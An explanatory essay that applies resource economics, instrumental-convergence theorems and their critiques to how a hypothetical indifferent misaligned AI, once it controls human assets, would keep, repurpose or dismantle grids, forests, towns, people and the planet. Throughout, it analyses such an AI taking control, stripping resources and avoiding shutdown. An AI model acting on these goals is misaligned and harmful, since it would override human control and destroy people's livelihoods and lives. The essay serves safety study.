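# Would a far-sighted misaligned AI keep, repurpose or dismantle what humans have built? What resource economics predicts

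## What is being predicted, and how does an owner decide what to keep?

Resource economics studies how owners use assets such as forests, mines and fisheries, and when it is profitable to conserve an asset, convert it to another use or use it up. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI ask a closely related question about what a powerful AI would leave standing if it came to control what humans have built and valued none of it for its own sake. Economic models give a more detailed answer than the familiar saying that such an AI would find another use for people's atoms, because the models compare an asset's value where it stands with the value of its materials and site in other uses.

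*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Suppose this AI so far controls a power grid, a forest and a town. The grid carries electricity to its wire mills. The forest's roots hold a hillside in place above the mills' reservoir, but the trees cover land that would suit solar panels. The town contains steel, copper, roads and several thousand people, some of whom know how to repair the mills. Bostrom's example gives little more than the general direction of events. It does not settle whether the grid is worth more to the AI as a grid or as scrap, or how long that would remain true.

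An AI of this kind is a misaligned optimizer, meaning that it pursues a goal its makers did not intend and picks the actions that best serve that goal. It is also indifferent rather than malicious. It values how people and their surroundings fare only as a means to its goal, so it will not give up any progress toward that goal to help or hurt them.

Philosophers make the same distinction by saying that something has final value for an agent that values it as an end, and instrumental value if it is a means to something else. For the paperclip AI, paperclips have final value, and the grid has at most instrumental value. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable AI need not come to value people as ends. He also warned against relying on instrumental value for safety. An AI that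 computes digits of pi might cooperate with humans while that yields more digits, but would destroy them once it expected destruction to yield more. An economist would ask when destruction becomes the better option, and whether that happens at the same time for a grid, a forest and a town.

The analysis assumes an indifferent optimizer with effective control, meaning that the AI decides what happens to these assets and nobody can stop it. Researchers disagree about whether real AI systems will be like this. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that self-improving systems would tend to turn their goals into economic utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) and to approximate rational economic behaviour. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gave reasons for doubt. No real system can maximize perfectly, because doing so is computationally intractable,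 and a system can pursue a goal reliably in familiar circumstances without searching for every new way to achieve it. Buyers may prefer such systems because they are more predictable. An AI's goals may also extend only a few years ahead, and greater intelligence may not be enough to take control from humans who hold the money, the legal rights and the allies. The arguments on both sides are theoretical, and resource economics cannot settle the disagreement. Its models apply if an AI of the assumed kind exists.

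### Four treatments and three kinds of asset

The AI can treat an asset in four ways. It can *keep* the asset in its present use because no other use would earn more, as might be true of a working grid. It can *repurpose* the asset by putting it, largely intact, to another use, such as storing wire in the town's school. It can *dismantle* the asset, either taking it apart for its materials or clearing it to use the site. Or it can *spare* the asset, leaving it in place although other uses would earn more.

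A forest looks the same from outside whether the AI keeps it or spares it. But a forest that the AI keeps is secure only while it contributes at least as much to making paperclips as whatever could replace it. Sparing a forest means making fewer paperclips every year, and an indifferent optimizer doesn't value the forest for its own sake. Anyone who predicts sparing therefore has to give another reason for it.

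The assets fall into three kinds, which the models treat differently. Living systems, such as forests and fish stocks, grow and renew themselves without labour. Built infrastructure is useful from the first day, but it wears out, and its metal has scrap value. People supply labour and knowledge, need food and shelter, and can act against the AI that controls them. An argument for clearing a forest may not apply to the grid, and an argument for keeping the grid may not apply to the people who now maintain it.

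### Opportunity cost, present value and two different rates

The paperclip AI paid nothing for the power grid, but keeping it rules out other uses of its materials and land. The copper could go into a new mill, and the land under the pylons could hold solar panels. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. This cost is easy to overlook because it involves no payment.

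The alternatives usually pay off at different dates, so an owner needs a way to compare them. The standard method converts each future amount into its present value, the amount that would be worth the same today. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a report for the UK Treasury, gives the usual formula, which divides the net benefit expected in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. For example, 100 units of resources due in ten years are worth about 61 units today at a rate of 5%, but only about half a unit at 70%.

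A great deal therefore depends on the discount rate, which can reflect two different quantities. Pure time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down results only because they come later. It is part of the agent's goals, and HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) describes it as "impatience". The rate of return, written *r*, is what a unit of resources earns per year in the best other investment, and it depends on what the agent is able to build.

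A discount rate can be much higher than the pure time preference it contains. The British government's 3.5% rate includes only 0.5 percentage points of pure time preference. Another point allows for catastrophic risk, and the remaining two reflect the expectation that people will be richer later and so will gain less from an extra pound. Freeman and Groom recommended cutting the standard rate to 3% for the first thirty years but left pure time preference at 0.5%. Until 2003, as HM Treasury notes, the government instead based its rate on the return that money would have earned in the private sector.

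A far-sighted, or patient, AI gives later results nearly the same weight as earlier ones, so its ρ is close to zero. Such an AI would not necessarily conserve things. Suppose its best factories return 70% a year. Ten tonnes of copper invested today then become the equivalent of seventeen tonnes next year, and copper left in an old power line misses that growth. An AI that cares about paperclips in the distant future has a strong reason to avoid that loss.

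The simplest version of this point is a theorem in economics. *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* describes a firm that can borrow and lend freely. The firm first chooses the investments with the highest present value, then borrows or lends to move the income to the dates its owner prefers, so the owner's preferences do not affect the choice of investments. A patient and an impatient owner of identical forests, facing the same market rate, would fell them at the same age. An AI that controls everything has no one to borrow from or lend to, so its *r* is the return on its own best projects. The formulas below for keeping or dismantling use this *r*, not ρ.

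### The holding rule

The owner's decision depends on five quantities. Let *y* be the services an asset provides in a year and *m* its yearly upkeep. Let *M* be its material value, which is the worth of its matter and stored energy minus the resources needed to take it apart. Let *g* be its site value, which is what the land, sunlight or position it occupies would yield per year in its best other use. Let *r* be the rate of return. All the amounts are in the same unit, such as money or tonnes of wire. *M* is a stock, available once, while *y*, *m* and *g* are yearly flows.

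Now compare dismantling the asset today with keeping it for one more year and dismantling it then. If the AI dismantles it today, it obtains *M* at once and invests it, which gives (1 + *r*)*M* by the end of the year, and the site earns *g* in the meantime. If it waits, it receives *y* − *m* over the year and can still collect *M* at the end. Waiting is at least as good when

*y* − *m* + *M* ≥ (1 + *r*)*M* + *g*.

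Subtracting *M* from both sides gives the holding rule:

**keep the asset while *y* − *m* ≥ *rM* + *g*.**

The AI keeps an asset as long as the value of its yearly services, minus upkeep, is at least a year's interest on the value of its materials plus the value of a year's use of its site.

This reasoning long predates concern about AI. Gaffney (1957), in *Concepts of Financial Maturity of Timber and Other Assets*, derived a similar rule for timber from a formula that foresters attribute to Martin Faustmann. (Gaffney's *g*, the value of the standing timber, is *M* here.) He compared the problem to deciding when to close a convention. Each extra hour ties up the delegates, who have other work to do, and the hotel, which could take other guests. Similarly, leaving trees standing ties up the capital in them and the land beneath them. Using growth figures for European larch and an interest rate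 of 2%, Gaffney found that the best age for felling is about 50 years when the owner counts both costs. Ignoring the cost of the land raises it to 66, and ignoring interest on the capital raises it to 80.

Gaffney extended the method to old orchards, buildings and machinery. An old building typically has no scrap value, so *M* and the interest term are both zero, and the owner should demolish it when its net income falls to the yearly value of the bare site. An owner who ignored the site's value would never demolish the building, because any income would look like an infinite return on an asset worth nothing. Similarly, the AI may demolish a house in the town even if the bricks are useless to it, because it could put something more productive on the site.

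Site value is the hardest of the five quantities to determine, because it depends on what the owner would do next. In forestry, the best alternative to the present trees is usually another stand of trees, whose value depends on when the owner will cut it. Gaffney therefore had to solve for the site value and the cutting date together. An AI faces a similar difficulty, because a hillside's value to it depends on the best thing it knows how to build there, and that will change as its technology improves.

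In an example with invented numbers, a power line delivers services worth 10 units a year and needs 3 units of upkeep, so its net services are worth 7. Its metal is worth 20 units after the cost of taking it down, and its strip of land would earn 1 unit a year in another use. At a rate of return of 5%, interest on the metal is 1 and the land adds 1, so the AI compares 7 with 2 and keeps the line. At 70%, interest on the metal is 14, so the AI compares 7 with 15 and dismantles the line. Its goal is the same in both cases, and only the rate of return differs. The decision changes at 30%, where the two sides are equal.

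Comparing present values gives the same answer. If the figures never change, the line earns 6 units a year more than its site would earn without it. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent income is worth 120 units today, six times the metal's value of 20. At 70%, it is worth less than 9, so the AI does better to scrap the line for its metal.

The AI might also repurpose the line, for instance by hanging sensors on the pylons. It would then apply the same comparison to the new use, counting interest on the conversion cost as a further expense. Looking only one year ahead can mislead when an asset earns little now but much more later. A mill that is idle until its ore arrives would fail the test this year, although it might be well worth keeping. In such cases the AI has to compare the present values of dismantling the asset at each possible date.

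So far *M* has stayed constant. If the AI expects it to rise by Δ*M* over the year, waiting also brings that gain, and the condition becomes *y* − *m* + Δ*M* ≥ *rM* + *g*. For a forest, Δ*M* is often the largest term, because the timber grows. *Optimal Forest Taxation under Private and Social Amenity Valuation* (Koskela and Ollikainen 2001) uses a model of this type, in which a landowner weighs the year's timber growth and the services of the standing forest against interest on the value of the timber and the site. The landowner also enjoys the forest's amenities directly, and if those amenities increase as the trees age, the landowner fells them later than a pure timber seller would. An indifferent optimizer would assign no value to enjoyment, but it would still count services it can use, such as roots that hold a hillside in place above its reservoir.

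Metal does not grow, but its *M* can rise too, for instance if the AI expects to be able to take things apart with fewer resources next year. Expecting such a rise gives the AI more reason to wait, but at high rates of return the rise has to be large. At a 70% rate of return, the AI would keep the power line for one more year only if it expected the line's material value to rise from 20 to at least 28.

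## How does the argument about atoms work, and what does its formal version prove?

The argument about atoms grew out of a more general claim about resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do useful work) would help the robot, as they would help with almost any goal, and its goal would give it no reason to care whom it hurt to get them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea its best-known form. The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Caplan (2016), an economist who was debating Yudkowsky, quotes a later version in which leaving you alive has an opportunity cost for a paperclip maximizer.

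In 2012 Bostrom named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the thesis to people. In a passage the philosopher Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom wrote that even an AI that only wants digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources. Humans might threaten such an AI, and they are in any case physical resources.

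### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The AI is indifferent to people and other living things.
2. The AI can achieve more of its goal with more matter and energy.
3. The Earth's surface, including people and what they have built, contains matter and energy that the AI could use.
4. Extracting them costs the AI less than they yield.
5. Nobody can stop it.

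It follows that the AI takes them.

The key step in the argument is that an AI able to collect sunlight in space can also take the energy in the biosphere. It gains from doing so if the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect, however much energy there is elsewhere. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes this point in reply to a common objection, that a powerful AI might leave the biosphere alone because the Sun and the asteroids offer far more than the Earth. The paper attributes a view of this kind to the physicist Frank Tipler.

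The reply is sound, but it has to account for what the AI's machines could have done in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot gains 10 units of resources a year at an asteroid and 3 units stripping a forest. An AI with a limited number of robots sends them all to the asteroids. It starts on the forest only when the good asteroid sites are so full that one more robot there would add less than 3 units a year. The argument shows that the AI will eventually strip the forest, but not that it will do so early.

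Living things could also die without the AI touching them. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze, which would kill forests and people but leave a steel bridge standing. People might also build a rival AI, which gives the first one a reason other than their atoms to act against them.

A larger gap in the argument is that the fourth premise, in the terms of the holding rule, means only that an asset's material value *M* is positive, which is not enough to justify dismantling the asset. The power line in the earlier example satisfies all five premises, but an AI with a 5% rate of return would keep it.

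The conclusion that the AI dismantles everything requires a further premise, that nothing it finds is worth more in place than its materials and site are worth for other uses. Defenders of the argument can reply that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange almost any matter into something more useful to it. That is a claim about technology, and it may become true of different assets at different times. It is least obvious for a power grid, which already supplies electricity the AI needs.

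### The formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to formalize the argument mathematically. They divide the universe into *n* regions, each in some state, such as a forest standing or felled. At each time step, the AI chooses an action for every region. That action and the region's current state determine the region's next state.

The AI also has a pool of resources, which includes machines and techniques as well as matter and energy. It divides these resources among the regions, and the share it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there. An action may use resources up, return them or produce new ones.

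For each region *i*, the AI has a utility function *U*ᵢ that gives a number for every state the region could be in. The AI chooses the plan that leads to the final state with the highest total, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ. It is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is the same for every state. In that case, it acts in the region only to get resources for use elsewhere.

The theorems rely on two more definitions. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources that went into it, and at least one action produces something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of actions that pay for themselves, since the panels take energy to build and later return it. (Strictly, the panels fit the definition only if a single time step is long enough for them to repay that energy.)

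There are three theorems:

- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the AI is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves free. Then at least one optimal plan includes an action that produces new resources in that region.
- **Theorem 2.** Suppose also that the resources from the cheap lunch would let the AI achieve more in the other regions than it could with no additional resources. Then every optimal plan includes such an action.
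- **Theorem 3.** Suppose the AI does care about the region, but the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ*u* to it. If the cheap lunch would add more than Δ*u* elsewhere, every optimal plan still includes such an action.

Theorem 1 allows for a tie, in which the AI could do equally well by taking nothing. Theorem 2 rules out the tie by requiring that the new resources be useful. Theorem 3 shows that an AI that cares a little about a region will still exploit it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The proofs are short, and the model is most useful for showing which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

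### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, where X stands for disorder. At each time step, the AI may burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. The AI may also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

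In a small example with numbers invented for this report, people live in a region of four bits, to which the AI is indifferent. Another region contains four 0s, which the AI wants to turn into 1s. If it leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to get the energy to flip the other two, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four human bits, it has enough energy to flip all four 0s.

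| Human bits burned | Most 1s the AI can end with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

The AI therefore burns the whole human region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as there are bits in the human region, every optimal plan burns all of the human bits or all but one.

On average, the AI gains half a 1 by burning a human bit and forgoes that gain by leaving the bit alone. Suppose the four human bits all start as 1s, and the AI values each of them at *w*, compared with 1 for a 1 in its own region. Leaving them alone gives a total value of 2 + 4*w* and burning them gives 4, so the AI leaves them alone only if *w* is greater than one half.

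An AI that gives the human region a high weight may still change it in ways its inhabitants dislike. If some of the region's bits start as 0s, an AI that cares enough about the region will turn them into 1s, even if the inhabitants prefer a different pattern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent of this kind would either use up the human region or remake it to suit its own values.

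### Where the dismantling comes from

Dismantling does not appear in any of the three theorems. They show that the AI takes at least one action in the region, and that this action yields new resources. A sustainable harvest would meet that condition, as would putting people to work or drawing electricity from a working grid. An AI that keeps the grid as a grid satisfies Theorem 2 as well as one that melts it down. Of the four treatments, the theorems exclude only leaving a region completely unused when it could supply something helpful.

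In their discussion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares go further, writing that an AI with no preferences about a region will "strip that region of resources whenever doing so yields net resources". This holds in the Bit Universe because the only way to get energy from a region is to permanently destroy part of it. The human bits provide no services while intact, and they never grow back.

The general model allows other rules. Consider a variation, invented here, in which bits can regrow. Whenever the AI leaves the human region alone for one time step, one burned bit there grows back as a 0, unless all four have been lost. This time the AI has eight 0s to convert, in two regions of four. The possible results are as follows:

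- If the AI never touches the human region, it has to burn four of its own bits, and ends with four 1s.
- If it burns the whole human region at once, it gets four units of energy. It burns two of its own bits for two more, and ends with six 1s.
- If it burns one human bit, waits for it to grow back and repeats this eight times, it gets eight units of energy and ends with eight 1s. The human region is then as full as it was at the start.

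Harvesting is now better than stripping, although stripping would still yield a net gain in resources. The AI is as indifferent as before, and the three theorems still hold. The only changes are to the regrowth rule and the number of 0s that make it worth harvesting for longer.

The result also depends on how much time the AI has. Eight harvests with a pause after each take sixteen steps. If the AI had only twelve steps to collect energy, it could burn eight bits and pause four times. It would take only the human region's growth at first, then use up the stock, leaving the region empty at the end.

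Modelling infrastructure requires a different change to the rules, because a power station does not grow back. The model could represent it as a bit that yields one unit of energy at every step while it stands. Burning it would yield one unit once. An AI with plenty of time would have no reason to burn it, although one with little time might.

The original model's treatment of time also pushes toward liquidation. Utility depends only on the final state, so the AI has no discount rate and does not care when a 0 becomes a 1. Stored energy earns no return. Both sides of the holding rule equal zero, because the human bits provide no net services, *r* is zero and the site has no other use. The AI therefore loses nothing by waiting, and the model does not predict when it will burn the bits. The AI burns them at some point because an unburned bit is of no use to an indifferent AI after the last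 step. An AI whose goal has no final date would not face that particular pressure.

The model also assumes that regions affect each other only through the shared pool of resources, which matters when assets support one another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries between regions. In the paperclip example, felling the forest could cause a landslide into the reservoir that serves the wire mills. A modeller could represent this by counting a stable slope as a resource that the forest provides, but would have to know to include it. A model that omits such connections understates the losses from dismantling.

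Unlike forests and power stations, people can respond to an AI by resisting, bargaining or repairing things. The bits in the Bit Universe don't do any of this, but the general model allows for trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an AI to trade with people as long as it gains more that way than by taking what they have by force.

### Objections about what an AI would want

Some critics of the theorems dispute that real AI systems would be indifferent or would seek great power. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that to establish that AI threatens humanity, one must show that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful for many goals. In his view, the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not show this, because they concern trade-offs between regions and give no reason to expect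 that an AI would place little value on the human region. The weight on that region is an input to the model, and designers could make it large.

Thorstad also describes what he calls the wise fool problem. The AI in these models is clever enough to overpower humanity, but its values are too crude for it to respond to reasons against doing so. He suggests several remedies designers might try. One is to multiply the value of each action by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. Another is to cap utility, so that enormous gains elsewhere could not justify enormous losses.

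Defenders can answer part of this. Theorem 3 covers an AI that cares about people to a limited degree, and the Bit Universe illustrates how an AI that gives a large weight to the wrong description of human welfare could remake people's surroundings. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that human preferences are complicated and independent of the AI's, so the two are unlikely to match. Thorstad correctly replies that their theorems do nothing to support this claim. An upper limit on utility would also do little to restrain an AI that is fully indifferent to people. As long as achieving slightly more of its goal is slightly better, the AI still gains by taking anything that yields more resources than it uses up in taking it.

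Thorstad accepts the result for an AI that is already indifferent, calling it "plausible, but not especially novel". He compares it to how he treats coffee beans, whose welfare means little to him and which he grinds to powder every morning. The comparison fits the theorems better than it fits the saying about atoms, because growers keep the bushes that produce the beans so that they can harvest them again next year.

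(His account of the model differs from the original in two details. He has the AI add up utility over all the time steps, which would give it a reason to hurry, and he lets it burn only 1s. His philosophical objections do not depend on either.)

A later paper, Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is mainly about a different theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. The theorem is, roughly, that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that we can learn little about how a particular trained system will behave by counting possible reward assignments. He observes that there are many ways to harm an old woman crossing the street and few ways to help her, but that this does not make a decent person likely to rob her.

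He also doubts that training errors would produce extreme indifference. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that language models interpret instructions less literally than the AI in the paperclip story, but weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real control, since a system can describe a moral reason correctly without acting on it.

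All these objections concern how likely an indifferent optimizer is, not what such an AI would do with a forest or a power grid once it had control.

### Objections about costs, time and alternatives

Gallow's criticism applies more directly to how an AI would treat assets. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to repurpose anyone's atoms, since that would only delay the milk. An AI calculating digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to repurpose them.

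The definition of a cheap lunch makes this cost easy to miss. A compatible cheap lunch uses only resources that the AI's existing plan leaves free, and it returns all of them. If the AI's time or machines are already fully occupied, there may be no such lunch. The delay then counts as a cost of taking an asset apart, which lowers *M* and favours keeping the asset.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead the AI looks. If its goal is to get milk that will arrive within the hour, no investment could pay off in time. An AI that will be calculating pi for a million years can stop for a long time to build more computers. For a far-sighted AI with an open-ended goal, Gallow's point mostly affects the order in which it takes things apart, and protects assets that would yield only slightly more resources than dismantling them would use.

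Gallow also objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares define outcomes too narrowly. In their model, different actions can lead to the same final state, and the AI cannot care which actions led there. A real AI might, for instance, dislike interrupting its work. The objection is fair and limits what the theorems show, although an AI might just as well enjoy dismantling things.

Gallow himself imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices become more likely than others. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires and toward choices that lead to more choices later, but no general bias toward acquiring resources. However, his method assumes that how much the AI wants one outcome can't be inferred from how much it wants any other. A goal of making as many paperclips as possible breaks this assumption, because someone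 who knows that the AI likes a thousand paperclips can infer that it would like a thousand and one even more. Random choice would almost never produce such a goal. Gallow's result therefore weakens predictions about AIs whose goals are unknown, but has little bearing on an AI that is known to want more of something.

The bias toward later choices could matter for infrastructure, since an AI that keeps a power grid can still scrap it next year, but would find it hard to rebuild the grid from scrap. But stored copper also gives the AI choices that copper in a power line does not.

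Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains why comparisons of this kind may have no general answer. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it, which vindicates part of the instrumental convergence thesis. But Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what such agents will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants to avoid the few bad ones, while one that finds most outcomes poor wants a better chance of the few good ones.

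An AI that keeps a grid has this year's electricity and can still scrap the grid next year, but it goes without the copper it could get by dismantling the grid this year. Neither option includes everything the other offers, so we can't predict the AI's choice from knowing only that it seeks power. We also need the quantities in the holding rule.

Tarsney objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results depend on specific rules for how regions change and produce resources. This is the most important objection for the treatment of assets, because those rules can determine whether an indifferent AI harvests a region or strips it, as the version with regrowth showed. Tarsney does expect predictions of power-seeking to be more reliable for an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power. That supports the claim that such an AI would try to take control of a grid, which it could do without dismantling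 it.

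## How much matter and energy is at stake?

One premise of the argument about atoms is that people, living things and buildings contain matter and energy an AI could use. The argument does not include the amounts, which matter because they set upper limits on two terms in the holding rule, an asset's material value *M* and its site value *g*. They do not measure the services an asset provides while it stands.

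### The main quantities

All people together weigh 398 million tonnes, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), based on a population of 7.95 billion and an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included. All living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, according to *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018). Doubling the carbon gives a good estimate of their dry mass (mass without water), about 1.1 trillion tonnes, most of it plants.

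In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimated that buildings, roads, machines and other human-made objects in use weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes. The total was growing by 30 billion tonnes a year, so it is now probably close to 1.3 trillion.

The Earth receives 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, according to Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, a study of how fast tiny self-copying machines could consume all life. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts the Earth's share of the Sun's output at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Together, these figures imply that the Sun emits about 3.9 × 10^26 watts. Yudkowsky also notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for 8 billion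 people. That is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

| Item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 398 million tonnes | Our World in Data |
| All living things, without water | 1.1 trillion tonnes | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Human-made objects in use, 2020 | 1.1 trillion tonnes | Elhacham and colleagues |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.75 × 10^17 watts | Freitas |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.9 × 10^26 watts | Calculated from Freitas and Yudkowsky |
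| Power used by human bodies | 8 × 10^11 watts | Yudkowsky |

### The biosphere as fuel and raw material

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the biosphere "an energy-rich environment". Citing Freitas, they write that the living matter on an average square metre of land holds about 100 megajoules (MJ) of chemical energy, and that the same area receives about 10 MJ of sunlight a day. An AI that burned all of this living matter would therefore get a one-time yield equal to about ten days of sunlight.

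Current data support Freitas's estimate for a square metre of land. Life on land contains 470 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 6 kilograms of dry matter per square metre. At 19 MJ per kilogram, the energy content of wood, that is about 120 MJ. Freitas assumed more matter and less energy per kilogram, and the two differences nearly cancel. The 2018 census still seems usable, because Bar-On, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Recent gains in global terrestrial carbon stocks* that most of the carbon the land has absorbed since 1992 has gone into nonliving stores.

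Freitas's estimate of the energy in the biosphere, about 10^23 joules, is roughly five times too high. He assumed twice as much carbon as the 2018 census found, and he applied the energy content of wood to a mass that included the water in living things. The corrected total is about 2 × 10^22 joules, and the sunlight reaching the Earth supplies that much in 33 hours. An AI couldn't easily collect all of it, because about 40% of living matter is underground, as roots and microbes.

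Freitas was also concerned about carbon, which machines made of diamond-like materials would need in large amounts. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, compared with 0.03% for the Earth's crust, so an AI in a hurry might harvest forests for it. But by Freitas's figures, the world's coal contains 10 to 20 trillion tonnes of carbon, at least eighteen times as much as all living things, and coal can also be burned for energy.

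Human-made objects are even less remarkable as raw material. Most of their mass is concrete and gravel, which people made from rock, and the Earth has vastly more rock left. The metals are worth more per tonne because people have already spent the energy to refine them.

### The land under the plants

The AI could instead clear the plants and use the land to collect sunlight. Freitas reports that land plants take up an average of 0.426 kilograms of carbon per square metre each year. That makes about 0.85 kilograms of dry matter, containing about 16 MJ. Large American solar farms generate 394 to 447 megawatt-hours per acre each year, or about 350 to 400 MJ per square metre, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research reported by pv magazine (2022). A solar farm therefore yields more than twenty times as much energy as average plant growth. In about four months, it produces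 as much energy as burning everything that lived on the site.

The exact ratio depends on the comparison. pv magazine USA's *Ethanol corn uses farmland area the size of New York* (2025) reports a study that found about 31 hectares of corn grown for ethanol match one hectare of solar panels. But plants store their energy and panels don't, so WashU's *Turning plants into power houses* describes a fairer test, in which the panels power a device that splits water to make hydrogen fuel. Over a year, this system stores about 10% of the sunlight's energy, compared with about 1% for typical crops. The paper behind that test, *Comparing photosynthetic and photovoltaic efficiencies and recognizing the potential for improvement*, reports that the gap narrows to a factor of two or three for short periods in ideal growing conditions.

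Suppose we apply the holding rule to these figures, with *M* at 120 MJ per square metre and *g* at 350 MJ a year, and ignore the cost of clearing the land and building the panels. At a 5% rate of return, a year's interest on the living matter is only 6 MJ. At 70% it is 84 MJ, about a quarter of the site value. If the AI clears a forest, it will probably do so to use the land, because the rate of return would have to reach about 290% a year before the plants' material value mattered as much.

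However, 350 MJ is an upper limit on *g*. The AI could put the same panels in a desert, on the sea or in orbit, so the forest's site is worth only what it adds beyond the best vacant alternative. That added value may be close to zero while good desert sites are vacant, but it rises as the AI fills the other places.

### Taking the planet apart

The planet itself contains far more matter than anything on its surface. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, more than five billion times that of everything people have made and still use. To take it apart completely, the AI would have to lift every piece away against the gravity of the rest. For a ball of uniform density, the energy this takes is

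3*GK*²/5*R*,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *K* is the planet's mass and *R* is its radius. For the Earth, this comes to about 2.2 × 10^32 joules, and the planet's dense core makes the true figure slightly higher. That is less than 40 MJ per kilogram on average, roughly what a kilogram of fat releases when it burns.

Dismantling the Earth would take about as much energy as the Sun puts out in a week. The sunlight that reaches the Earth would take about 40 million years to supply it. An AI that wanted to dismantle the planet quickly would need another source of energy, most obviously collectors around much of the Sun. It would have to build those from other matter first, so it would get to the Earth's own matter late. The collectors would also leave the Earth dark and frozen unless the AI let the planet's small share of sunlight through.

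### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Freitas uses a standard formula for the power *P* that the planet radiates at an average surface temperature *T*, measured in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero):

*P* = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴.

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* measures how readily its surface radiates, and *σ* is a physical constant. Freitas sets *ε* to 0.97, which makes *P* about 2.8 × 10^7 × *T*⁴ watts. With sunlight as the only source of heat, the temperature settles at 281 kelvins, or about 8°C. Adding heat from industry has the following effects:

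- About 10^16 watts, or 6% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, raises the average temperature by 4°C.
- About 5 × 10^16 watts, or 30% of the sunlight, raises the average to 27°C.
- About 3.7 × 10^17 watts, or twice the sunlight, raises the average to 100°C.

Real warming would be greater, because these figures leave out the heat that greenhouse gases trap. If the AI's industry doubled its power use every year, it would go from causing 4°C of warming to making the surface hot enough to boil water in a little over five years.

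Solar panels on the ground add little heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. The danger comes from energy that would not otherwise have heated the surface, such as nuclear fusion or power beamed from space. An AI that relies on sunlight at the surface competes with living things for land, but one with these other sources can overheat them without needing their land.

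Once industry was releasing 10^16 watts, it would use as much energy every 24 days as the whole biosphere contains. Burning the biosphere would then hardly be worthwhile, but industry's waste heat would already be changing the climate.

Machines can also survive temperatures that would kill living things. Sapphire, one of the materials Freitas considers for his tiny machines, doesn't soften until about 2,070 kelvins.

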